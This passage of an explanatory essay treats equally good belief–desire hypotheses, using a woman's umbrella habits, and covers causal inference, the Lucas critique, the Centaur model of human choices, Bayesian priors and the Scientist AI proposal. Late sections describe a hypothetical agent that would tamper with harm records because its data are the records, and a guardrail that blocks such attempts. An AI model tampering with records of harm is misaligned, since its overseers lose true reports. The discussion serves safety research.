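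The theorem covers all questions about doing taken together, and assumptions about what causes what can still settle many of them. Even without such assumptions, the record narrows the possible answers, as in the bounds that Bellot and colleagues derive. In the town, the screen changes nothing for people who have already looked, so the share carrying umbrellas must be between 29 and 79 per cent.

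*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies individual histories instead of frequencies. Several models may account for the same history and still predict different results for an intervention. The paper measures how far we have to depart from the history before their predictions differ.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas described a related problem in economics in a 1976 paper. Governments compared policies using models whose equations, estimated from past data, described how people spent, saved and set wages. As Marcellino and Salmon quote him, Lucas argued that these equations summarise people's best decisions in the circumstances they faced. People decide differently when circumstances change, so any change of policy will also change the equations.

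The standard example is inflation. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. But the pattern depended on what workers and firms expected prices to do. Once they expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappeared.

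The same thing could happen with umbrellas. Suppose it rains on 40 per cent of days, and the local radio station is right 80 per cent of the time when it announces rain. With the preferences H1 gives her, the woman carries her umbrella if she thinks the chance of rain is above 0.5, so she carries it whenever the station announces rain. The station wants to keep its listeners dry, so it decides to announce rain every day. Once she realises that the announcement no longer depends on the weather, she puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and leaves her umbrella at home.

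In this case, the station would not have discovered the problem through a small experiment. If the station had announced rain on a few randomly chosen days, she would have carried her umbrella on all of them, because she still trusted the announcements. The experiment would have correctly shown what she does after a surprising announcement under the old policy, but under the new policy she believes something different when she hears the same words.

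Lucas thought his point mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting but was fundamental for comparing policies, which is also where the argument about scoring reaches its limit. Marcellino and Salmon report that many economists accepted the critique almost without question, while many others ignored it. The critique encouraged economists to estimate people's tastes and constraints, which a policy might not change, and to predict people's responses from them. That approach needs a belief–desire hypothesis, so it brings back the ambiguity that the forecaster could ignore and that left the effect of a percentage subsidy open.

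### What an agent must know to cope with change

The causal hierarchy theorem describes what data leave undetermined. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead ask what an agent must have learned if it does well when its environment changes. They consider local interventions, which change a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing its value, shifting it or swapping yes for no. They also allow mixtures, in which each change happens with a known probability. The agent knows which change has occurred.

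Suppose we know an agent's utility function and what the agent would choose after every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks, if these choices are optimal, they determine the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. Nearly optimal choices determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the loss of utility when that loss is small. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions after any such change.

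The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose the town may put an awning over the woman's whole route, and tells her the chance q that it will do so today. She has H1's costs and knows that it rains on 80 per cent of mornings. Leaving the umbrella has an expected cost of (1 − q) × 0.8, and carrying it costs 0.5, so she starts to leave it when q passes 0.375. An onlooker who knows her costs and sees where she switches can calculate the chance of rain. At q = 0.375, her chance of getting wet without the umbrella must be 0.5, so the chance of rain is 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

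The onlooker must know her actual costs, though. Under H2 she also switches at 0.375, because her chance of getting wet then falls to 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125, which makes the two options equal when a soaking has a cost of 4. An onlooker who assumed H2's costs would therefore conclude that the chance of rain was 0.2. The theorem shows that good decisions reveal a causal model when the goal is known, but it doesn't rule out different combinations of beliefs and desires that explain the same choices.

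The theorem also applies to predictors, since a prediction is a kind of decision and its score a kind of utility. The proof covers only decisions that do not affect the outcome, so it applies to a prediction only if the people do not react to it. A predictor that stayed accurate through every change to the town, including the council's screen, would need to have learned that cautious people are more likely to look at forecasts, but it would not need to rank H1 above H5.

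A predictor that copes with only a few kinds of change may have learned much less about causes, and the theorem does not explain how any predictor could learn a causal model. Richens and Everitt stress that training cannot determine which causal model is correct if the training data fit more than one. For example, a program that learns to assign labels from features can, with enough examples, learn how often each label occurs with each feature. These frequencies do not generally show whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, which the program must learn to stay accurate when one of them changes.

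### Is probability theory enough?

Pearl has argued that we cannot answer causal questions in the language of statistics alone. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, disagree. In their main example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin. If Z is the severity of the headache, T the dose and Y how long the headache lasts, then, apart from random variation,

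T = Zᵃ and Y = Zᵇ/Tᶜ

where a and b are positive. If c is zero, aspirin does nothing, yet people who take more of it have longer headaches. If c is positive, aspirin helps, but the headaches of people who take more may still last longer on average.

To work out what would happen if we assigned the dose, Mlodozeniec and colleagues write down a single probability distribution that covers both the people in the survey and imaginary people who receive an assigned dose t. They assume that severity has the same distribution in both groups and that aspirin works the same way, so only the rule that sets the dose differs. Ordinary probability theory then gives an expected headache duration proportional to t⁻ᶜ, so if c is 1, doubling the dose halves the average duration. They never use Pearl's notation for interventions, which they regard as a convenient shorthand.

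This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the answer depends on assumptions connecting the two groups, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data alone cannot supply them. There are six ways to connect every pair of the three variables with causal arrows without creating a loop, and all six fit any survey equally well. An unnoticed influence on both the dose and the headache, such as a fever, could also make the answer wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider their dispute with Pearl mainly about wording, since he often uses "statistical" only for associations between observed variables.

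This does not conflict with Richens and Everitt either. A distribution that covers both the observed town and the town with the screen contains the same information as a causal model. But we could write one such distribution for a town of cautious and carefree people and another for a town of forgetful ones. Probability theory gives 40 per cent from the first and 58 per cent from the second. If we are unsure which to use, it gives an average weighted by how probable we first thought each was.

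Experiments can supply some of the missing information. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) presents a system that keeps several candidate models of, say, a chemical reaction and tries to choose the experiment most likely to tell them apart. Murphy scores the system on its predictions for new experiments, because different mechanisms may predict similar results. In one test, the system found a law with three factors that are not in the true law, but its predictions still met the benchmark's standard of accuracy. So even for questions about interventions, a predictor can leave open whatever does not affect the answers.

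### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, a general predictor of human choices, and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text. The collection contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. During training, they scored the model only on the probabilities it gave to the participants' choices.

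Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers gave a familiar task a new cover story, changed a task's structure or tested it in a subject area that the training had not covered. These tests go beyond in-distribution prediction. Psychologists usually decide what their participants see, so Psych-101 is more like a record of people who were shown a forecast than of people who looked for one.

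Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar objection about a task that tests whether people plan ahead or repeat what was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of planners and repeaters when it plays whole sessions of this task by itself, but according to the paper, this resemblance in output does not show that Centaur reaches its choices as people do. If the argument about scoring is right, we should expect training to produce only this resemblance, since the score depends on the output alone.

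Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested how well such models generalise to new experiments. They trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Their main comparison covers eight of these, built on Qwen3 and Llama 3. The table gives average losses, so lower figures are better.

| | New participants, same experiments | 18 new experiments |
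|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight models | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst of the eight models | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Best model not trained on Psych-101 | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Improvement from a Qwen3 model ten times as large, after training | 0.014 | 0.104 |

On familiar experiments, the eight models score almost the same as one another and as a reproduction of Centaur, which scored 0.524. On new experiments, the gap between the best and worst is about nine times as wide. This may be partly because the new experiments are harder to predict. But all fourteen models beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, and only three did on new ones. The researchers could therefore learn very little from the near-tie on familiar experiments about which models would do well on new ones.

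### Changing what the model reads

Other critics altered the text they gave to Centaur. Xie and Zhu (2025) kept only the participant's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025) either removed the instructions, kept only the choices or added misleading instructions. Each study used four experiments. According to Oh and Gobet, these studies found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the instructions or with only the choices.

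If Centaur ignores the instructions, it will fail whenever an experimenter changes only the instructions. But its training did little to make it use them. Within any one Psych-101 experiment, the instructions usually come with a particular kind of stimulus and feedback, from which a model can infer the task. A model that does this can score as well as one that uses the instructions.

Oh and Gobet repeated the test with their eight models on 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained, where 1 means all of it and 0 means the model did no better than chance.

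| What the model reads | Share of its advantage that remains |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with vague words such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of stimuli and feedback | −0.12 |
| Past choices and a list of the available responses | −0.26 |

These models do not rely on past choices alone. Oh and Gobet found that the high accuracy Xie and Zhu had obtained from past choices held for two of the tasks but not on average. Shuffling the order of earlier trials affected predictions in a task where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, but hardly affected them when people picked the odd one out of three objects, a task in which order carries no information.

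The negative scores may partly reflect how the models behave in an unfamiliar situation. A model that had lost the relevant information and took this into account would guess evenly and score 0. These models did worse, so they were confidently wrong, perhaps because they had never seen such vague text in training. The test also used smaller models than Centaur, and it removed instructions rather than replacing them with different ones. A model could lose 16 per cent of its advantage without the instructions and still fail to follow new ones.

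Oh and Gobet propose using their models to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment is predictable, so that psychologists can see how far their theories fall short. They do not claim that the models explain anyone's choices. A predictor doesn't need a hypothesis to provide this estimate, as long as its training covered that kind of experiment.

Neither Psych-101 nor its larger successor, Psych-201, follows individuals from one experiment to another, so researchers can't use them to test whether a model given a person's gambling choices could predict how she would respond to a weather forecast. Knowing which of her choices came from her beliefs and which from her desires would help with that kind of prediction.

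## What a Bayesian world model's posterior does with equally good hypotheses

A Bayesian world model has to give each of H1 to H5 a probability, whereas the neighbour with his tally needs no opinion about them. A world model models how the world, here including the woman with the umbrella, produces the data. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives the hypotheses before taking the data into account, and its posterior is the set it gives them afterwards. Suppose the prior gives 0.5 to H1, 0.2 to H2, 0.1 to H3, 0.15 to H4 and 0.05 to H5.

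Bayes' rule determines how data D change the odds between any two hypotheses:

P(Hᵢ | D) / P(Hⱼ | D) = [P(D | Hᵢ) / P(D | Hⱼ)] × [P(Hᵢ) / P(Hⱼ)]

Observationally equivalent hypotheses assign the same probability to any record of the usual kind, so the first fraction on the right is always 1 and the odds never change. After one ordinary morning or a thousand, the model assigns probability 1 to her carrying it tomorrow, but the probabilities of H1 and H2 are still 0.5 and 0.2.

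Data can change the probability of the five hypotheses as a group. Suppose the model also contains a hypothesis on which she tosses a coin each morning. It starts with a probability of 0.5, and the other five start with half the priors given above. Ten mornings with the umbrella have a probability of 1/1,024 under the coin hypothesis and 1 under the others, so the combined probability of H1 to H5 rises from 0.5 to 0.999. H1 is 2.5 times as probable as H2 both before and after. In general, if C is the class of hypotheses equivalent to H, then

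P(H | D) = P(C | D) × P(H) / P(C)

The first factor depends on both the data and the prior, but the fraction depends only on the prior. Joseph Kadane, who co-wrote the dollars and yen example, wrote about identification in Bayesian statistics in 1974. Dale Poirier pointed out in 1998 that data can still change the probability of an unidentified quantity if the prior links it to one that the data identify.

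For example, her accepting the rental offer would rule out H2 and H4 and raise the probabilities of H1, H3 and H5 to 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. The combined probability of H1 and H5, the hypotheses on which she thinks rain likely, would rise from 0.55 to 0.85, even though her choices from menus of acts cannot identify her credence in rain. If we had swapped the priors of H1 and H3, that combined probability would have ended at only 0.23.

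### An average, a favourite or a range

The model can also be used to predict whether she would leave the umbrella at home after accepting a forecast of 40 per cent. She would under H1 and H5 but not under H2, H3 or H4, so the model gives a probability of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 that she would leave it. If the record contains only ordinary mornings, this figure comes entirely from the prior.

A model that used only its likeliest hypothesis, H1, would assign a probability of 1 to her leaving the umbrella. Under the scoring rule in the previous section, that prediction has no loss if she leaves it and an infinite loss if she carries it. The prediction of 0.55 has a loss of 0.60 if she leaves it and 0.80 if she carries it.

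Averaging avoids this overconfidence, but the resulting probability doesn't show what it is based on. Another model might also predict 0.55 because its data included a thousand mornings when she accepted this forecast, and she left the umbrella behind on 550 of them. One more such morning would hardly change that model's prediction, but it would move ours to 1 or 0.

We can show the difference by repeating the calculation with many priors. Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa developed this approach for economic models in a 2021 paper. They keep a single prior for whatever the data identify, let the prior vary freely over the rest, and report the range of answers. Every one of these priors gives 1 for tomorrow's ordinary morning, but the answers for the forecast range from 0 to 1, however many ordinary mornings are in the data.

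A range from 0 to 1 is correct but little use to anyone who has to make a decision. One compromise is to limit how far the prior can vary. If the odds of her leaving the umbrella could be up to three times higher or lower than the original prior implies, the probability that she leaves it is between 0.29 and 0.79.

Economists face the same choice in the models of bus engines and market entry. They usually assume that the random amounts in the payoffs follow one convenient distribution. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Norets and Shimizu, 2022) instead allows almost any smooth distribution, built from a varying number of simple ones. The data then narrow the agent's payoffs only to a set of values, and the posterior concentrates on that set without shrinking to a single point in it.

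In their simulations, the convenient distribution gives misleading results when it is wrong, especially for what-if questions. When they relaxed it in a model of medical care and absence from work, their uncertainty about such questions grew. Even then, the posterior within the set depends on the prior. Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide showed in 2012 that, with a large sample, a standard Bayesian interval for a quantity of this kind tends to lie inside the range of values that fit the data. The interval excludes other values that fit equally well only because of the prior.

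### Simplicity as a prior

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits, and a prior can quantify this preference. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. If each extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's prior probability, one that is ten bits more complex than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a simplicity prior does not single out the planner and reward function that we would call reasonable. Given the simplest pair that fits a person's policy, a short program can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function. Another short program can then turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. If the two steps together never add more than c bits, every degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than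 the simplest pair that fits.

Negating both the planner and the reward function is another short step. Negating them twice restores the original pair, so the complexities of a pair and its negation differ by at most c bits. A simplicity prior therefore keeps the odds between them within a factor of 2ᶜ of even.

How informative that is depends on c. If c is 3, the odds between H1 and H5 can range from 8 to 1 to 1 to 8. If c is 20, they could be a million to one. Our prior's odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a difference of 3.3 bits, which a language might produce if its command for finding the highest number were shorter than its command for finding the lowest. But a program that picks the lowest number could also be H1 written in costs, so we can't use its length to decide between H1 and H5.

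The value of c depends on the programming language. Switching between two languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language that encodes the reasonable pair as the single digit 0 and gives every other pair an enormously long encoding. They call a language c-reasonable if the conversions above never add more than c bits. Defining what else makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

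They also argue, without proving it, that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest one. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions people disagree about. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If all this added 20 bits, the reasonable pair would start out about a million times less probable than a degenerate one.

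This is a serious problem for a machine meant to work out what people want, but it matters less for prediction. The degenerate pairs in the theorem reproduce the person's whole policy, so a world model that gave them nearly all the probability would still predict her correctly wherever that policy applied.

Simplicity helps least where the umbrella hypotheses differ most in their predictions. The numbers in H1 are not obviously simpler than those in H2. H3 would have a somewhat lower prior probability because it needs an extra number for the cost of carrying. On a record of identical mornings, H4 would probably have the highest prior, since "she carries it" is a very short program.

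Bayesian statistics also penalises flexible hypotheses without an explicit preference for simplicity. Murphy's system gives all its candidate models the same prior by default, but it scores each one by averaging its fit over all the parameter values the model allows. Suppose one candidate is simply that the woman is rational. Carrying the umbrella costs her 0.5, her chance of rain could be anything from 0 to 1, and the cost of getting caught could be anything from 0 to 4, with all combinations equally probable. She would carry the umbrella under about 61 per cent of them. Under the habit hypothesis she was certain to carry it, so the first morning favours habit by about 1.6 to 1. Later mornings don't change this ratio, because every combination that fits the first morning also predicts that she carries the umbrella on the later ones.

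### Other sources for the prior

A model with data on many people can learn part of its prior from them. Suppose 200 other women also carried an umbrella every ordinary morning and later accepted a forecast of 40 per cent, and 140 of them then left the umbrella at home. If we have no reason to think this woman is different, the observed frequency of 0.7 is a better answer than the guess of 0.55. But these data do not help the model choose between H1 and H5, because the 200 women would have behaved the same way if they were all perverse.

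The woman's own words are another source. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the Montréal organisation LawZero, describes a way of preparing training data that suits this case. Measurements, proven mathematical results and the outputs of executed code enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a "communication act", a record of who said what, where and when. Whether the claim is true is an unobserved variable that the model has to infer.

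If the woman says that it hardly ever rains in her town, the record therefore shows only that she said so. How much this changes the posterior depends on how probable the remark was under each hypothesis. If its probability was 0.5 under H2 and H3, 0.2 under H4, and 0.05 under H1 and H5, the answer to the question about the forecast drops from 0.55 to 0.13. If she was equally likely to say it under every hypothesis, perhaps to reassure a visitor, the answer stays at 0.55. The odds between H1 and H5 remain 10 to 1 in both cases, because the woman in H5 says whatever the woman in H1 would say.

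People's judgements of their own rationality are a less reliable source, as the disagreements over the Allais paradox suggested. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people notice biases in others more easily than in themselves. An explanation based on someone's self-assessment would therefore partly depend on how the interviewer asked the questions.

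Some researchers use theories of limited computation to explain apparent biases as the best use of a brain with little time and memory, in the kind of environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that such theories could in principle supply a prior over planners, but they consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also reject the assumption it requires, that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

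Brain scans could separate hypotheses that predict different scans, but the model would also need a prior over what the signals mean, since the same signal could stand for desire or aversion.

That leaves normative assumptions, which a designer puts into the prior. Giving H5 a probability of zero would change what the model implied about the woman's welfare but not its predictions about her behaviour, because H5's probability would go to H1, which predicts the same behaviour. An assumption about the odds between H1 and H2 does change predictions, and a failed forecast can prove it wrong.

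### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems that answer questions from a posterior of this kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to bring about any particular outcome. Mindermann, who helped prove the simplicity theorem, also worked on the proposal.

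In this design, a world model generates causal theories that might explain the data, with probabilities that approximate a Bayesian posterior. A neural network, called the inference machine, then estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is correct, averaging over the theories. Because the theories are causal, the system can estimate what would happen in situations that have never arisen. It could treat the forecast of 40 per cent as an intervention rather than as something the woman chose to look up.

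Bengio and colleagues consider the design safe partly because it averages over theories. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, they want the system to report the average risk instead of arbitrarily adopting one theory. They apply this to ambiguous instructions too. A system that kept several interpretations could refuse an action that was dangerous under any sufficiently plausible one.

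The prior in their proposal falls exponentially with the length of a theory in some chosen language. They say that the choice of language is an important question, and that it remains open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories. This affects another advantage they claim, that each well-posed question has a unique correct probability according to the world model and more computing power brings the network closer to it. For the forecast, that probability is 0.55. If the theories were described in another language, the prior might be different and the correct probability might be 0.3, and more computing power would then bring the network closer to 0.3.

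Limited computing power can also shift the odds between theories that fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to underestimate a theory's fit if its predictions take a lot of computation to work out. They see this as useful because it would lead the system to use chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. But a theory in which someone weighs probabilities and drawbacks takes more computation than one in which she acts from habit. With many people and many circumstances to model, the habit theory could gain probability relative to its rivals merely because its predictions take less computation.

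### Cautious bounds

An average can also hide a danger that only some of the hypotheses predict. Suppose the woman has hurt her shoulder, and carrying the umbrella would make it worse. A computerised assistant considers showing her a forecast of 40 per cent, hoping she will leave the umbrella at home. The plan is harmless under H1 but certain to cause harm under H2, H3 or H4. Averaged over all five hypotheses, the chance of harm is 0.45.

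*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares equally good hypotheses to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, that member may be outvoted. If it instead acts on the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it can never underestimate the danger.

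Real committees would include some very implausible theories, so the paper proposes a way to exclude them. We rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In the umbrella example, this fraction is 1 for H1, 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for H2, 0.15/0.85 = 0.18 for H4, 0.1/0.95 = 0.11 for H3 and 0.05 for H5. If α is 0.2, we keep H1 and H2 and treat the plan as certain to cause harm. If α is 0.3, we keep only H1 and treat the plan as safe.

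Bengio and colleagues prove that with a small enough α, the true theory is likely to stay on the list. Their proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never increases on average as data arrive, so the probability that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most one in ten. With a probability of at least 0.9, therefore, the true theory's posterior never falls below a tenth of its prior. More generally, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the theory is always on the list, and the highest estimate of harm on the list is at least as high as the true one.

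This result is suitable for H1 to H5 because it does not require the data to distinguish between equivalent theories. The paper's other main result, that the posterior converges on the true theory if each observation is an independent draw from the same source, assumes that no two theories give the observations the same probabilities.

The guarantee still depends on the prior. If H2 is true and has a prior of 0.2, a 90 per cent chance of keeping it requires α to be less than 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Since nobody knows which theory is true, a designer has to choose α for the least probable theory she wants the guarantee to cover. The guarantee cannot cover a theory with a prior of zero.

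Small values of α also make the system very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. An agent tries to maximize its winnings over up to 25 turns, while a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In 10,000 runs for each setting, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost everything, so explosions and winnings were both low. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than averaging over the posterior.

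The paper also describes two theories of what the system is learning to predict, which could be whether harm has occurred or whether someone has *recorded* harm. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so they keep their prior odds. If the records become inaccurate, the data will favour the theory about records, because the data are the records. An agent guided by that theory might see nothing wrong with tampering with the records.

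With a small enough α, both theories probably stay on the list as long as the records are accurate. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. It has to act before the two theories' predictions diverge, because after that the evidence would count against the correct one.

LawZero has since described the guardrail in more detail. Its network, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before answering a user, the system estimates how likely harm is if it answers and how likely the same harm is if it stays silent. If the difference is too great, it gives no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working and estimates that telling the user this figure has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm,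 so the system withholds it.

Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its own answers, a requirement that LawZero calls consequence-invariance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) bases a formal argument for the system's safety on this requirement. Consequence-invariance keeps the Predictor from favouring one of the equivalent hypotheses about the woman because of the effects its answer would have. It provides no other basis for choosing among them, so the probability of 0.55 would still come from the prior.

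### Would a trained network keep the rivals?

So far we have assumed that the model calculates its posterior exactly. In practice there are far too many theories to list, so a Scientist AI would use neural networks trained to approximate the posterior and averages over it.

Ordinary training doesn't push a network to keep H2 once it has H1, because equivalent hypotheses get the same score. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the network does just as well if it assigns all its probability to one of them. After training on ordinary mornings, it might answer the question about the forecast with 0, 0.55 or 1, depending on chance details of training.

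The proposed training for the Scientist AI instead teaches a network to generate each theory in proportion to the theory's prior multiplied by its fit to the data. For H1 and H2, the target ratio is 5 to 2, so a network that generated them equally often would have a training loss above zero, even though both theories fit perfectly.

This corrects a network that generates H2 too rarely, but perhaps not one that never generates it. Bengio and colleagues compare the network to someone with very poor sight who has to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. She knows her altitude and can make guesses based on the mountains she has climbed, but she can't be sure she has found them all unless she visits every spot. They suggest giving the system every theory human scientists have proposed, so that it at least overlooks none of those. They acknowledge that the training methods have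 so far worked only for short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than today's leading AI systems.

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a system in which a neutral estimator checks the output of a more creative generator. The estimator could reject a bad theory, but a good theory that the generator never produced would have to come from another source.

A system that lists its hypotheses explicitly can still lose some of them. Murphy's system may discard all but its most probable models to save computation, and he warns that a discarded model can become useful later. He recommends keeping a varied collection even when one model has nearly all the probability. His system prompts a language model for new candidates when its best model predicts badly. If the best model were H1 and the data were all from ordinary mornings, H1 would predict perfectly, so the system would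 not prompt for alternatives such as H2.

We could check for this kind of collapse on problems small enough to solve exactly, such as the umbrella example. We would give a network the five priors and the record of ordinary mornings, and see whether it outputs 0.55 or a value close to 0 or 1.

### Finding the observation that would separate them

A model that has kept the rivals can use their disagreements to work out what to observe next. Murphy's system chooses experiments by an approximate version of a standard measure, the expected information gain, which is how much an experiment's result should reduce uncertainty about which model is true. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Each umbrella hypothesis predicts a definite choice, so if the model gives one of two choices a probability of q, the expected gain is

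−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

For the rental offer, q is 0.65, the combined probability of the hypotheses under which she rents. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the narrower question of what she would do after a forecast of 40 per cent.

| Test | What it separates | Bits about which hypothesis is true | Bits about her response to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary morning | nothing | 0 | 0 |
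| A job at the swimming pool | H4 from the rest | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| A red sky | H2 from the rest | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| The rental offer | H1, H3 and H5 from H2 and H4 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| A forecast of 40 per cent | H1 and H5 from H2, H3 and H4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The forecast is the best test, provided she accepts the forecaster's figure. If she leaves the umbrella, only H1 and H5 remain. If she carries it, a red sky can then show whether H2 is true, and the rental offer can distinguish H3 from H4. The model starts with 1.92 bits of uncertainty, and these tests can remove at most 1.68. The other 0.24 bits are uncertainty between H1 and H5, which no test of her behaviour is expected to reduce.

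The best test also depends on what we want to know. The rental firm, for example, has no reason to run a test that separates H1 from H3. If someone wants to know how she would respond to a trustworthy forecast but can't arrange one, making her the rental offer is a better test than waiting for a red sky. If she turns the offer down, she would carry the umbrella after the forecast too. If she accepts it, the probability that she would leave the umbrella rises to 0.85.

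A model that had collapsed onto H1 could not find any of these tests, because it would assign probability 1 to a single result of each test and so calculate an expected gain of zero. It would do this even for the forecast of 40 per cent, which has a 45 per cent chance of refuting H1 under the full posterior.
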